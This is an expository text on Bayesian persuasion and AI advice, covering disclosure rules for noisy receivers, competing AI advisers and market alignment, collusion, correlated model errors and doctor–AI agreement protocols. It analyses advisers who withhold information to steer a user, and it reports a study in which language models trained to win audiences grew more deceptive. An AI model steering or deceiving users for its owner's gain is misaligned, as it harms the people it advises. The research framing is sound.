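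## How much does disclosure designed for a rational reader lose on a less rational one?

The assistants described so far have tried to serve the person they advise, even when they misjudged what she wanted. Other advisers, like the drug company that sponsors the doctor's software, have a stake in her decision. In 2011 the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow proposed a model of such advice called Bayesian persuasion. In the model, an adviser wants the receiver to make a particular decision. Before learning the state, the adviser commits to a disclosure rule that specifies the message for each possible state. The receiver knows this rule and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

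The disclosure rule that works best on a rational receiver often leaves her indifferent between two options. A slightly less rational receiver may then choose the option the adviser doesn't want, and the adviser can lose half or all of what it could have had.

### The prosecutor and the judge

*Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (Chen and Lin, 2023) uses Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example. A prosecutor wants every defendant convicted, while the judge gets a utility of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. If the prosecutor reveals nothing, a rational judge acquits everyone, and if he reveals everything, she convicts the 30% who are guilty.

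He does better by reporting "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. The judge then hears "guilty" in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases, and exactly half of those defendants are guilty. This leaves her indifferent between convicting and acquitting them. In the model she breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour, so she convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that only 30% of all defendants are guilty. No reporting rule can produce more convictions, because a rational judge convicts only when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so at least half of the people she convicts must be guilty. Her verdicts are right 70% of the time, the same as if she acquitted everyone without listening.

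If the judge is instead Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, she is still indifferent after a report of "guilty", so she convicts only half the time. After a report of "innocent", she convicts about once in 22,000 cases. The prosecutor wins convictions in 30% of cases, exactly what he would get from this judge by revealing everything.

He can recover much of the loss by misreporting fewer innocent defendants. If he reports "guilty" with probability q overall, including every guilty defendant, the chance of guilt after that report is 0.3/q. Convicting is then better than acquitting by 0.6/q − 1, and the share of defendants convicted after a "guilty" report is

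q / (1 + exp(−β(0.6/q − 1)))

At q = 0.48, the prosecutor misreports 26% of innocent defendants instead of 43%. The chance of guilt after a "guilty" report rises to 62.5%, the gap between the verdicts is 0.25, and the judge convicts after 92% of these reports. Overall, 44% of defendants are convicted, which is about the best the prosecutor can do.

The optimum moves towards openness because the Boltzmann curve is steepest where the judge is indifferent. Suppose the prosecutor starts from q = 0.60 and reports truthfully on one more innocent defendant per hundred defendants. He loses half a conviction, since the judge would have convicted that defendant half the time. But his remaining "guilty" reports become more credible, which gains him about 2.5 convictions. The two effects balance at q = 0.48.

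The table gives the results for other values of β. The "standard rule" is the one designed for a rational judge, and the "best rule" is the one that works best for the prosecutor at that β.

| β | Convictions, standard rule | Best q | Convictions, best rule | Judge correct, standard rule | Judge correct, best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.8% | 0.41 | 36.4% | 65% | 77% |
| 5 | 30.3% | 0.44 | 38.2% | 70% | 83% |
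| 10 | 30.0% | 0.48 | 44.4% | 70% | 81% |
| 20 | 30.0% | 0.52 | 49.7% | 70% | 78% |
| 100 | 30.0% | 0.57 | 56.8% | 70% | 73% |
| Infinite | 60.0% | 0.60 | 60.0% | 70% | 70% |

Every noisy judge in the table is right more often than the rational judge once the prosecutor adapts to the noise. The rational judge convicts on barely sufficient evidence, so the prosecutor gives her no more than that. He cannot count on a noisy judge to convict in a close case, so he has to make the case clearer. He must know that she is noisy for her to have this advantage. If he keeps the standard rule, her noise does not help her.

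### From the courtroom to the quality badge

Feng and colleagues prove that this pattern holds well beyond the courtroom. They consider a platform that wants a user to accept an offer, such as a product or a ride request, and that earns the same from every acceptance. If the user is rational, an optimal rule for the platform is to give every offer above some quality cutoff the same badge and reveal the quality of each remaining offer. This rule, which they call censorship, stays optimal at every β. Only the cutoff changes, and a less rational user should get at least as much information as a more rational one. An assistant that shares the user's goals, however, may have reason to give a less rational user less information.

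The shape of the Boltzmann curve explains both halves of the rule. Take β = 1 and two equally common products that would leave the buyer better off, one by 1 and the other by 5. If the platform reveals which is which, she buys the first 73% of the time and the second 99%, or 86% on average. If both carry the same badge, her expected gain is 3 and she buys 95% of the time. The comparison reverses for two products that would leave her worse off by 1 and by 5. She buys 5% of the time if she cannot tell them apart and 14% on average if she can, because most of the mistaken purchases are then of the product that would leave her worse off by only 1.

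A rational buyer rejects both bad products whether the platform gives detailed listings or just says "don't buy", so a platform that assumes rationality could use the simpler message. Feng, Ho and Tang (2023), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, show that this simplification can lose much of the platform's earnings when buyers are noisy. Even if the platform knows β, the best rule that uses only "buy" and "don't buy" can earn less than the best cutoff rule by a factor that grows with the number of quality levels. If the platform doesn't know β, the two-message rule designed for a rational buyer guarantees no fixed fraction of what the platform could have earned.

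### What the 50% and 89.96% figures measure

A platform rarely knows how rational its users are, and it usually shows the same badge to all of them. If it knew a user's β, it could choose the rule that earns the most from her. Feng and colleagues ask what fraction of that payoff a single rule can guarantee for every β.

With a less rational user, the censorship rule designed for rational users always secures at least 50% of what the best rule for her β would. Its badge leaves her no worse than indifferent, so she accepts a badged offer at least half the time, and no rule could do better than having her accept all of those offers. The best rule for her β has a narrower badge, so both rules reveal the offers that the first rule doesn't badge and earn the same from them.

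The bound is exact. Suppose two-thirds of products are good and worth 1 to the buyer, while the rest are bad and cost her 2. Buying without any information is worth nothing on average, so if the buyer is rational, the platform can badge every product and sell every time. With the same badges, a buyer with any finite β buys only half the time. But if β is large, removing the badge from a small share of the bad products would bring her purchases close to 100%. The loss is therefore greatest when the user is almost perfectly rational. Similarly, in the courtroom example, the standard rule gets 96% of the attainable convictions at β = 2 but 53% at β = 100.

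A rule designed for unknown rationality secures at least 89.96% of the attainable payoff, so a platform can gain at most 10.04% of that payoff by measuring each user's rationality and tailoring its disclosure to her. In the product example, the rule removes the badge from about 30% of the bad products, or 10% of all products. It therefore gives up 10% of sales to a perfectly rational buyer, and it falls short by about the same fraction with a buyer whose β is near 3. A broader badge would do worse with the second buyer, and a narrower badge would do worse with the first. In the courtroom example, the corresponding q is about 0.54. The prosecutor gets convictions in 54% of cases from a rational judge instead of 60%, and in 41% instead of 44% from a judge with β = 10.

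Both percentages measure the platform's payoff. Feng and colleagues prove that the robust rule can be chosen so that the user, whatever her β, does at least as well as under the rule for rational users. They describe the extra transparency as a benefit to both parties, which is correct, but the user's baseline is low. The judge with β = 10 is right 70% of the time under the standard rule, 75% under the robust rule and 81% under the rule that is optimal for the prosecutor given her β. If he told her the truth, she would be right more than 99.99% of the time.

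The guarantee also requires the platform to earn the same from every acceptance. A drug company paid per prescription meets this condition, but one that also compensates patients for side effects does not. When the platform's payoff depends on the state, the 2023 paper proves that no rule can guarantee any fixed fraction for unknown β, even with only two states. Both papers consider only users with two options, so they do not cover a doctor choosing among several drugs.

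### A receiver who may do anything nearly as good

The Boltzmann formula describes one specific pattern of error. A more cautious adviser might assume only that the receiver chooses an action whose expected utility is within γ of the best available, and prepare for whichever of those actions is worst for the adviser. Yang and Zhang (2024) motivate this model in *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* with a seller who knows which of his apples are good. A third of the apples are good, and if he labels those and just under half of the bad ones "probably good", he can sell about two-thirds of his stock. But if the buyer thinks that 32% of the apples are good instead of a third, she never buys.

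The standard courtroom rule gets no convictions from a judge of this kind, because acquitting is as good for her as convicting. The prosecutor can again fix this by misreporting fewer innocent defendants. The judge has to convict if that is better for her by more than γ, so he can secure convictions in almost 0.6/(1 + γ) of cases, which is 54.5% for γ = 0.1. Chen and Lin prove that this kind of adjustment works whenever each action is the only best one in some state. They also prove that a tolerant receiver cannot help the adviser much. If the judge used her tolerance of 0.1 entirely in the prosecutor's favour, he could get convictions in 66.7% of cases.

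Without their condition, the adviser can lose the entire payoff that the standard model predicts. Suppose the adviser earns 1 if the receiver takes action A in state 1, and 0 otherwise. The receiver is indifferent between A and B in state 1 and strictly prefers B in state 2. She can therefore always take B without making a mistake, whatever message the adviser sends. If the states are equally likely, the standard model predicts an average payoff of 0.5 for the adviser, but the worst case is zero.

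Boltzmann choice nearly fits this model. Chen and Lin show that a Boltzmann receiver with n actions chooses one within log(nβ)/β of the best with probability at least 1 − 1/β. The judge with β = 10 therefore chooses an action within 0.30 of the best at least 90% of the time. A prosecutor who makes the gap slightly larger than 0.30 gets convictions in at least 41% of cases, close to the optimum of 44%. The same guarantee holds for many other patterns of error.

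Finding the best rule is harder in this model. An adviser facing a rational receiver loses nothing by simply recommending an action. Yang and Zhang give an example with two actions in which any rule that only recommends an action gets at most half of what is possible, even though the adviser and the receiver want the same thing. In a third, very rare state, both actions are worthless. The receiver's tolerance is so wide that she is sure to choose well only when she is certain of the state. With two messages, the adviser has to use the same message for the rare state and another state, so the receiver can't tell them apart. A third message, "neither", lets her do so. The example is extreme, since the tolerance equals the whole range of her utility. In general, a message may have to convey the whole set of actions that the receiver might take, and Yang and Zhang prove that no efficient algorithm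 finds the exact optimum unless P = NP. They give efficient algorithms for problems with few states or few actions.

### A rational receiver with slightly unknown preferences

The receiver may also be perfectly rational but have preferences the adviser knows only approximately. In the courtroom example, some judges might convict when guilt is 50% likely and others only at 51%. The standard rule gets no convictions from the stricter judges, but a prosecutor who aims for 51% gets every judge to convict in 58.8% of cases.

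Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026), in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, prove that for almost all payoffs the receiver could have, the adviser's loss shrinks to zero as its uncertainty about those payoffs does, provided that it chooses its disclosure rule with the uncertainty in mind. This holds whether the adviser maximises its worst-case payoff or minimises its worst-case regret. They also prove that the result holds for a given problem exactly when the adviser's attainable payoff does not depend on how the receiver breaks ties.

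The exceptions are cases where the adviser cannot break the tie by making the evidence slightly stronger. In the main example, a job candidate is equally likely to be qualified or unqualified, and chooses what evidence a recruiter will see. She gets 1 from a long contract, 0.1 from a short one and 0 from a rejection. The recruiter strictly prefers the short contract to the long one if she is unqualified, and is exactly or almost indifferent between them if she is qualified. If he is exactly indifferent, he is willing to offer the long contract only when he is certain that she is qualified, and full disclosure gives her an average of 0.5. If the long contract is worth even slightly less to him than the short one, he never offers it and she gets less than 0.1. Stronger evidence cannot help her, because he would refuse the long contract even if he were certain that she was qualified.

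"Almost all" is meant in the mathematical sense, and Gradwohl and colleagues warn that real institutions may produce the exceptions. For example, an official who is punished for wrongly approving an application, but not for passing it up to a superior, will approve only when certain. They also show that however small the adviser's uncertainty is, it still causes a substantial loss in some problems.

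### Why the answers differ

The table compares the three kinds of robustness in the courtroom.

| Departure from the standard model | Convictions, standard rule | Convictions, adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann choice, β = 10 | 30% | 44% |
| Any verdict within 0.1 of the best | 0% | 54.5% |
| Required chance of guilt between 50% and 51% | 0% | 58.8% |

The standard rule fails in every row because it relies on a tie between the two verdicts. A Boltzmann judge splits her choices evenly at a tie, so the prosecutor keeps half of his convictions, whereas in the other rows the worst case is a judge who always acquits. Under the adjusted rules, the result depends on how far the judge may depart from perfect choice. A tolerance of 0.1 is a tighter restriction than β = 10, even though the model with the tolerance assumes a hostile judge, because the Boltzmann judge sometimes chooses the worse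 verdict even when it lowers her payoff by much more than 0.1.

The published guarantees also use different benchmarks. The results on approximate choice and on unknown preferences compare the adviser's payoff with what it would get from a perfectly rational receiver, here 60%. The 89.96% figure is a fraction of the best payoff attainable at the receiver's own β, and that payoff is only 38% at β = 5. An adviser can therefore secure nearly 90% of the attainable payoff and still get much less than it would from a perfectly rational receiver.

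### What the receiver still has to know

All three models assume that the receiver starts from the right prior and knows the disclosure rule, and that the adviser follows it. The model with a tolerance also covers small errors in the receiver's belief. Chen and Lin show that if her belief is off by at most ε, measured as the largest error in the probability of any event, she loses at most 2ε by acting on it.

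Large errors do far more harm, as with the doctor who trusted an outdated error rate for her sponsored software. In the prosecutor example, they remove the 60% ceiling, because it depended on the judge knowing the prosecutor's rule. If she believes he reports only 10% of innocent defendants as guilty, he can report everyone as guilty, and even a perfectly rational judge will convict them all.

Chen and Lin also study a receiver who doesn't know the adviser's rule but meets the same adviser repeatedly and learns how to respond using a standard learning algorithm. The adviser can always do almost as well against her as against a rational receiver who knows the rule, and in one of their examples it does much better.

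## Can competing AI advisers protect a user who makes mistakes?

A drug company that provides a doctor's only AI adviser can keep most of the value of its information for itself. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) calculates how little the user may gain in a model where she guesses a string of bits and the AI's owner wants her to guess 1 as often as possible. If the bits are independent, the disclosure rule that is best for the owner does not improve her guesses. If they are correlated, it raises her score by at most half.

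Collina and colleagues studied a user advised by several companies with different interests. They proved that in equilibrium she can do almost as well as with a perfectly aligned adviser, even if no company shares her goals. One version of the result covers a user who chooses with Boltzmann noise.

### Interests that cancel out

Suppose two companies each make a drug and offer a doctor an AI adviser. Drug A is right for 30% of patients and drug B for the rest, and both AIs can tell which drug a patient needs. The doctor gets 1 point for prescribing the right drug and 0 otherwise. Each company also gets 1 point when she is right, plus 2 points whenever she prescribes its own drug.

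If company A were her only adviser, it would do what the prosecutor did. Its AI would recommend drug A for 60% of patients, and she would be right 70% of the time. Company A would average 0.7 + 1.2 = 1.9, and company B would average 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5. But if company B's AI can tell her the right drug for every patient, doing so raises company B's average to 1 + 1.4 = 2.4, which gives it a strong reason to tell her.

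Exactly one company earns the extra 2 on each patient, so the average of the two companies' utilities is always the doctor's utility plus 1. Collina and colleagues call this property market alignment. It requires non-negative weights w_i that add up to one, and a constant c, such that for every action and state

−ε ≤ Σ w_i U_i(a, y) + c − u(a, y) ≤ ε

Here U_i is company i's utility and u is the doctor's. In the example, both weights are 1/2, c is −1 and ε is 0. The theorem holds even if nobody knows the weights.

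### The proof for a rational user

Let V* be the doctor's expected utility with a single, perfectly aligned adviser, and let V be her utility in some equilibrium, meaning that no company can gain by changing only its own AI.

1. Suppose one company switches to the rule that a perfectly aligned adviser would use. The doctor can ignore all the other advisers, so she now gets at least V*. This step needs her to best respond.
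2. Her actions in each state after the switch are the same whichever company switches. This step needs her to learn her exact best action, because she then takes it no matter who told her.
3. No company gains by switching, so each company's expected utility after its switch is at most what it gets in equilibrium.
4. Multiply each company's inequality by its weight and add them up. By step 2, every left-hand side refers to the same outcome, so market alignment applies to the sum. The left side is at least V* − c − ε, and the right side is at most V − c + ε. Therefore V ≥ V* − 2ε.

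If the doctor uses company A's AI out of habit, step 1 fails. Company B then gains nothing from giving honest advice, because she never hears it.

The companies must also respond to each other. Collina and colleagues show this with an example in which a judge hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer whose utilities add up to hers. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty. Suppose each lawyer plans as though the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict everyone anyway. The defence lawyer presents half of the guilty as innocent. The judge listens to both and is right two-thirds of the time, no better than if she had convicted everyone.

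### When she learns only roughly what is best

Step 2 is fragile. Suppose the doctor also has an old drug worth 0.5 to every patient, while both new drugs are worth 0.9 to the same half of patients and 0 to the rest. Without more information, she expects 0.45 from a new drug, so she prescribes the old one. Each company gains an extra 0.5 when she prescribes its own drug and loses 0.5 when she prescribes its rival's, so the companies' biases still cancel exactly. Each company's AI can report either which patients will respond to the new drugs or a minor detail that nearly always leads her to choose that company's drug when the choice is close.

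If both AIs report only details, a rational doctor stays with the old drug, and everyone gets 0.5. If company A switches to reporting who will respond, company B's detail still tips the close choice, so nearly all responders get drug B and company A's payoff falls to about 0.45. Company B is in the same position, so neither switches, and the doctor gets 0.5 instead of the 0.7 she would get with an aligned adviser, even though ε is 0.

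Now suppose she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 20, and the detail makes drug B look better by 0.01. She gives drug B to only 55% of responders. Company A gets 0.48 if both AIs report details and about 0.68 if it reports who will respond instead, so it switches. It helps that her choices shift gradually as one drug looks better than the other, because a company no longer loses nearly all its sales over a trivial difference.

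In the general version, the user truthfully reports her expected utility for each action in every round of conversation, then chooses by quantal response. Suppose her final estimates differ by at most η depending on which company made the honest switch. Each term exp(β U(a)) and the sum in the denominator then change by a factor of at most e^(βη), so each choice probability changes by a factor of at most e^(2βη). The changes in probability, summed over all actions, are at most δ = e^(2βη) − 1. Step 4 now compares slightly different outcomes, which weakens the bound by at most δ, and the guarantee becomes V ≥ V* − 2ε − δ.

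In this version, V* is what the noisy user would get from the aligned adviser, so it already includes a loss of up to log(n)/β. Step 1 changes too, because a Boltzmann user may not ignore the other advisers. Step 1 still works if the honest adviser makes the user's estimates nearly right whatever the others add.

A higher β reduces the loss from noise but increases δ. The table shows both bounds for two actions.

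| β | Noise, log(2)/β | δ at η = 0.01 | Total | δ at η = 0.001 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.020 | 0.713 | 0.002 | 0.695 |
| 5 | 0.139 | 0.105 | 0.244 | 0.010 | 0.149 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 0.221 | 0.291 | 0.020 | 0.090 |
| 20 | 0.035 | 0.492 | 0.526 | 0.041 | 0.075 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 6.389 | 6.396 | 0.221 | 0.228 |

When βη is small, δ is about 2βη. The total is then smallest at β = √(log(n)/(2η)), where it is about 2√(2η log(n)). Halving the loss therefore requires estimates that agree four times as closely.

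These bounds exaggerate the problem. With two actions, a difference of η in her estimates changes the probability of either action by at most tanh(βη/2), which is 10 percentage points at β = 20 and η = 0.01. If we use the exact worst case for each term, the smallest total at η = 0.01 is about 0.07 instead of 0.24. The tension is still real, because a perfectly decisive user can switch drugs over any difference, however small.

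Collina and colleagues bound η in terms of the conversation's length, assuming that the user's knowledge and the AIs' knowledge overlap more than they complement each other. With two actions, their formula requires about 4 × 10^22 rounds to guarantee η = 0.01 with 99% probability. The theorem explains how noise can help, but it gives no useful figure for a real conversation.

They also suggest that a strategic user might adopt these rules on purpose to encourage honesty. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) supports this idea in a related model. In that model, a receiver who commits in advance to a randomised policy can make truthful advice an equilibrium and still get the highest possible payoff. But a doctor's ordinary mistakes don't necessarily follow such a policy.

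### Testing every adviser and keeping one

In the third version, the doctor tests all the advisers and uses only the one that gives her the highest expected utility. Step 2 then holds automatically, because if any company switched to the aligned rule, she would use only its AI, and the outcome would be the same whichever company it was. She gets at least V* − 2ε, even if an aligned adviser could not teach her the exact best action.

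Instead of reasoning about several advisers at once, she now has to measure how well she would decide with each AI, on her own patients, when using it as well as possible. To tell an adviser that makes her right 75% of the time from one that makes her right 70% of the time, she would need about 1,250 patients for each by the usual statistical standards, and the right answer for every patient. A small extension of the proof covers imperfect testing. If her score for each adviser is off by at most τ, she is guaranteed to choose an honest adviser only when it is better by more than 2τ, so the guarantee becomes V* minus twice the larger of ε and τ.

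Random errors in testing can do more damage. In *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers*, Wolitzky (2026) models a buyer who sees only noisy signals of quality. Adding sellers raises either quality or the chance of a sale if the signals are informative enough, but if they are too noisy, there is no trade however many sellers compete.

The theorem also assumes that companies care about the user's decisions, even when she uses a rival's AI. A company that cares only about fees may behave differently. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) describes a provider that can answer with 70% accuracy at a cost of $0.25 or with 90% accuracy at a cost of $1, and charges 25% above cost. After paying, a user who values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02 gains $1.09 from the cheap mode and $0.55 from the expensive one. The only rival offers her a gain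 of at most $0.38, so the provider keeps her with either mode and chooses the expensive one because it is more profitable.

A user who picks the most convincing adviser, instead of the one that most improves her decisions, gives advisers another bad incentive. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences. In their sales task, a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, even though they had told the models to stay truthful.

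### Do real models' differences cancel?

Collina and colleagues tested market alignment with language models in place of companies. In one experiment, a model with a common-sense prompt stood in for the user and rated 1,000 ethical scenarios. The researchers reworded the prompt 100 times to create 100 imperfect advisers. In another, 100 such advisers tried to match people's average ratings of films. The best weighted combination of advisers had a lower mean squared error than the best single adviser in both experiments, by about 52% for ethics and 75% for films. In a third experiment, on opinion polls, combinations of up to nine language models matched individual Americans' answers better than any single model did.

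These results show that a mixture can be closer to a person than any of its parts, but they do not establish that ε is small. The theorem depends on the largest error over all actions and states, while the experiments measured the average error. The experiments also used the models' ratings and opinions as proxies for companies' interests, and the two may have little to do with each other.

The film data count against one reason for expecting market alignment. If every developer aims at the user's goals and misses at random, the errors average out as developers are added, so a plain average of the advisers should do well. With 10 actions and 100 states, Collina and colleagues' formula gives about 2,120 independent developers for ε = 0.05 with 95% confidence. For films, the plain average did worse than the best single adviser, which suggests the advisers tended to err in the same direction.

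The researchers also simulated the version in which the user picks one adviser. Up to six companies took turns making profitable changes until no profitable changes remained. The user never got less than the theorem guarantees. In some cases with ε above zero, she got exactly that much, so the bound cannot be improved in general. Moving from one company to two usually gave her a significant gain. The simulated user was perfectly rational, so these runs don't show how well real people would do.

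### One adviser for everyone

A company may want different things from different users. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many users. If companies can set a separate policy for each user, they compete for each one separately, and a similar condition protects every user. That protection can disappear if each company must use one policy for everyone.

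In a scaled version of their example, two users need a fact that both companies know. Company 1 gains 1 if user 1 learns it and 2 if user 2 does not, and company 2 has the same payoffs with the users swapped. If each company must use one policy for both users, it gets 1 when both learn the fact and 2 when neither does, so both companies stay silent. If they can use a separate policy for each user, company 1 gains by telling only user 1 and company 2 by telling only user 2, so both users learn the fact.

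The follow-up also allows companies to have different information, but its benchmark is then an aligned adviser who knows only what the relevant companies all know. If company A alone has seen an unpublished trial of its drug, the theorem does not guarantee that the doctor will learn the result.

### Shared interests, collusion and shared mistakes

The two drug companies' biases cancelled because every prescription that one lost went to the other. Suppose instead that the drugs are equally good, only 30% of patients need either, and each company makes half of the sales and gains 3 from each sale. Both companies now want the doctor to treat more people. If both AIs recommend treatment for the same 60% of patients, including all who need it, she is right 70% of the time, and each company averages 0.7 from correct decisions plus 0.9 from sales, or 1.6. Full disclosure would give each company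 1 + 0.45 = 1.45, so neither will disclose. The theorem gives no guarantee in this case, because no weighted average of the companies' utilities is close to the doctor's. Adding an insurer that values correct treatment as she does, and gains 3 from each untreated patient, would make the biases cancel again.

Companies might also collude, since an equilibrium rules out only profitable changes by a single company acting alone. In the original example, the companies' combined payoff is twice the doctor's utility plus 2, so even a cartel would want her fully informed. But suppose company A gains 4 from each prescription of its drug and company B gains only 1. Market alignment still holds exactly, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Compared with full disclosure, company A's misleading 60% rule raises its own payoff from 2.2 to 3.1 and lowers company B's from 1.7 to 1.1. Company A could therefore pay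 company B between 0.6 and 0.9 to stay silent, and both would be better off.

Mistakes that all the AIs share lower V* itself, because an aligned adviser with the same false belief would give the same bad advice. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors, so second opinions may become less independent as models improve.

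### When she counts the same evidence twice

A user who consults several advisers has to work out how much of their evidence overlaps. The software's flag in the first example raised the probability of infection from 25% to 75%. If three AIs raise the same flag from the same data, the probability is still 75%, but a doctor who treats the flags as independent calculates 99.6%.

Economists call this error correlation neglect. In *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022) proved that a sender with unlimited signals can make such a receiver hold any belief the sender chooses in each state of the world. In a related paper, Levy and colleagues show that the owner of several news outlets can mislead readers who judge each outlet correctly on its own. A company could do the same with several AI brands. Competition does not remove the problem. *Polarized extremes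 and the confused centre*, by the same economists, finds that competing political campaigns can still manipulate voters who make this error.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986) had reached a similar conclusion about advisers who provide verifiable evidence in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. A sophisticated and well-informed decision maker may get all the relevant information without competition between advisers, but competition is not generally enough to ensure this for someone unsophisticated or poorly informed. It can be enough in some cases, such as when the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed.

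A doctor who tests the advisers and then uses only one cannot double-count their evidence. But if the companies have different information, she misses what the other advisers could have told her.

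## Can a person and an AI reach agreement without ideal reasoning?

A doctor can talk a case through with an AI. The AI gives an estimate, she replies with hers, and each revises after hearing the other. Early theorems about such conversations applied only to perfect Bayesians who share a prior. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces this assumption with a much weaker one, that each party is right on average, and keeps the same limit on the length of the conversation. These models assume that both parties report honestly.

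### Agreement within a thousand messages

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same prior and update by Bayes' rule on different evidence, their estimates must be equal once those estimates are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Neither has to reveal any evidence, because each can treat the other's estimate as evidence.

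Aumann left open how long two people would have to talk to reach agreement. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), Scott Aaronson proves that if they take turns stating their current estimates, 1/(ε²δ) messages are enough to bring them within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, however much each of them knows. For a 90% chance of coming within 10 percentage points, that is 1,000 messages. Aaronson reports that he first expected the length of the conversation to explain why honest people disagree, but his proof shows that it does not.

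Two Bayesians agree to within ε after about 1/ε² messages because neither can predict which way her own estimate will move next. While they disagree by more than ε, each message moves the listener's estimate by roughly ε in an unpredictable direction. A random walk with steps of this size reaches 0 or 1 after about 1/ε² steps, at which point the answer is certain and they can no longer disagree.

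People don't argue this way. Aaronson imagines that Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice tells him that she puts it at 90%. If both are Bayesians with a shared prior, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average. Few people enter an argument expecting either side to adopt the other's view so fully.

The theorem assumes that both parties share a prior and update exactly. The promised 90% is a probability under that prior, so it means little if the prior is wrong. Exact updating is also unrealistic, because a case described by 10,000 yes-or-no facts has 2^10,000 possible states, far too many for anyone to track. Aaronson designed a procedure that lets limited reasoners imitate perfect ones, but its running time is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and 1/(δ³ε⁶) is a billion when ε and δ are both 0.1.

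Agreement does not guarantee accuracy either. In the two-bit example, if the doctor knows one bit and the AI knows the other, both put the chance that the bits differ at 50%. They agree at once and stop, although together they know the answer. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question when the estimate two people agree on is approximately correct.

### Being right on average

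Collina and colleagues study a doctor and an AI who discuss one patient after another and learn the true outcome each time. The AI has data from many more patients than the doctor has seen, but the doctor notices things that are hard to record, such as how a patient reacts to touch.

The doctor is conversation calibrated if her estimates are right on average, given her own current estimate and the AI's last one. For example, among all the patients for whom the AI estimated 60% and she then estimated 80%, about 80% must have the infection. The same must hold for every other pair of estimates in every round, and the AI must meet a matching condition on its turns. A perfect Bayesian with a correct prior passes this test because her estimates are right on average given everything she has heard, while the test depends only on the last two estimates.

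Suppose the AI first estimates 60% for each of 100 patients. The doctor examines them, then raises the estimate to 80% for half of them and lowers it to 40% for the rest. If she is conversation calibrated, the outcomes are as follows.

| Doctor's reply | Patients | Infected | AI's average squared error | Doctor's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 50 | 20 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
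| All | 100 | 60 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Her reply lowers the error by 0.04, which is the square of the 20-point disagreement. This always happens when the party who replies is calibrated. If the outcomes y in a group average v, then for any other estimate w,

average of (w − y)² = (w − v)² + average of (v − y)²

Here v is the doctor's estimate and w is the AI's. On the AI's next turn the roles swap, and any correction it makes to her estimate lowers the error again.

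The limit on the conversation's length follows. Suppose more than a fraction δ of the conversations are still going after some round, because their last two estimates differ by more than ε. That round lowered the average squared error by at least δε². The error starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below zero, so there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds, the same number as in Aaronson's theorem. With ε = δ = 0.1, at least 90% of conversations end in agreement within 1,000 rounds. Real conversations could be much shorter. In the example, the error starts at 0.24, which allows at most 240 rounds, and the doctor's first reply reduces it by 40 times the minimum.

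The number of patients is a bigger obstacle. With the algorithms that Collina and colleagues use, the averages settle after a number of cases proportional to 1/(ε⁶δ³). In the example, that is a billion patients, ignoring constants, or 200,000 years of work for a doctor with 5,000 appointments a year.

### Naming a treatment instead of a number

Doctors rarely state probabilities, so Collina and colleagues also let the doctor and the AI exchange recommendations. Each recommends the action with the highest expected utility under their own beliefs. They agree when each thinks the other's choice has an expected utility within ε of the best. The calibration condition now applies to the doctor's unspoken beliefs, which must be right on average over all cases in which the AI recommended one particular action and she then recommended another.

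Exchanging recommendations instead of probabilities lowers the limit to about 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds in the example. When a calibrated doctor rejects a recommendation because she thinks another is better by ε, average utility in those cases rises by ε, whereas a disagreement of ε between two probabilities lowers the squared error by only ε². The difference between the limits is larger when there are many possible outcomes. With 20 possible diagnoses, the limit is 20,000 rounds for probabilities but still 100 for recommendations.

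Suppose the right decision for each of the 100 patients is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. The AI recommends treating everyone and is right for 60% of them. The doctor recommends treating only the first group, and is right for 80% of that group and 60% of the other, or 70% overall.

This improvement depends on her naming the action she believes is best. If she has the same beliefs but chooses with β = 5, she is right only 66% of the time. In the AI's records, 71% of the patients she wants to treat would then be infected, as would 42% of those she wants to leave alone. The AI would accept both kinds of recommendation, and the conversation would end without correcting her mistakes.

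### The half that engineers can guarantee

Collina and colleagues give an efficient method for making any predictive model conversation-calibrated. For each round and each range of answers the doctor might give, the AI keeps a separate record of patients' outcomes. A standard forecasting algorithm converts each record into estimates that are right on average in the long run. The method works with any partner, even one who chooses her answers to make it fail.

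The AI's half of the guarantee is useful on its own. Suppose an overconfident doctor gives each patient in a group a 90% chance of being infected, when 70% of them are. The AI learns to reply with 70%, which lowers the average squared error by 0.04. But if she then insists on 90%, the error goes back up and the two never agree. The proof of agreement assumes that she is calibrated too.

It also relies on her to do most of the thinking. In this method the AI uses the patient's file only for its opening estimate and bases its later estimates on the records of her answers. If she is calibrated and the mix of patients is steady, the records will confirm her number and the AI will accept it on its second turn. Any gain in accuracy then depends on how well she combined the AI's opening estimate with what she saw. If her answers were random, the AI's second estimate would move towards the overall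 infection rate and could be worse than its first.

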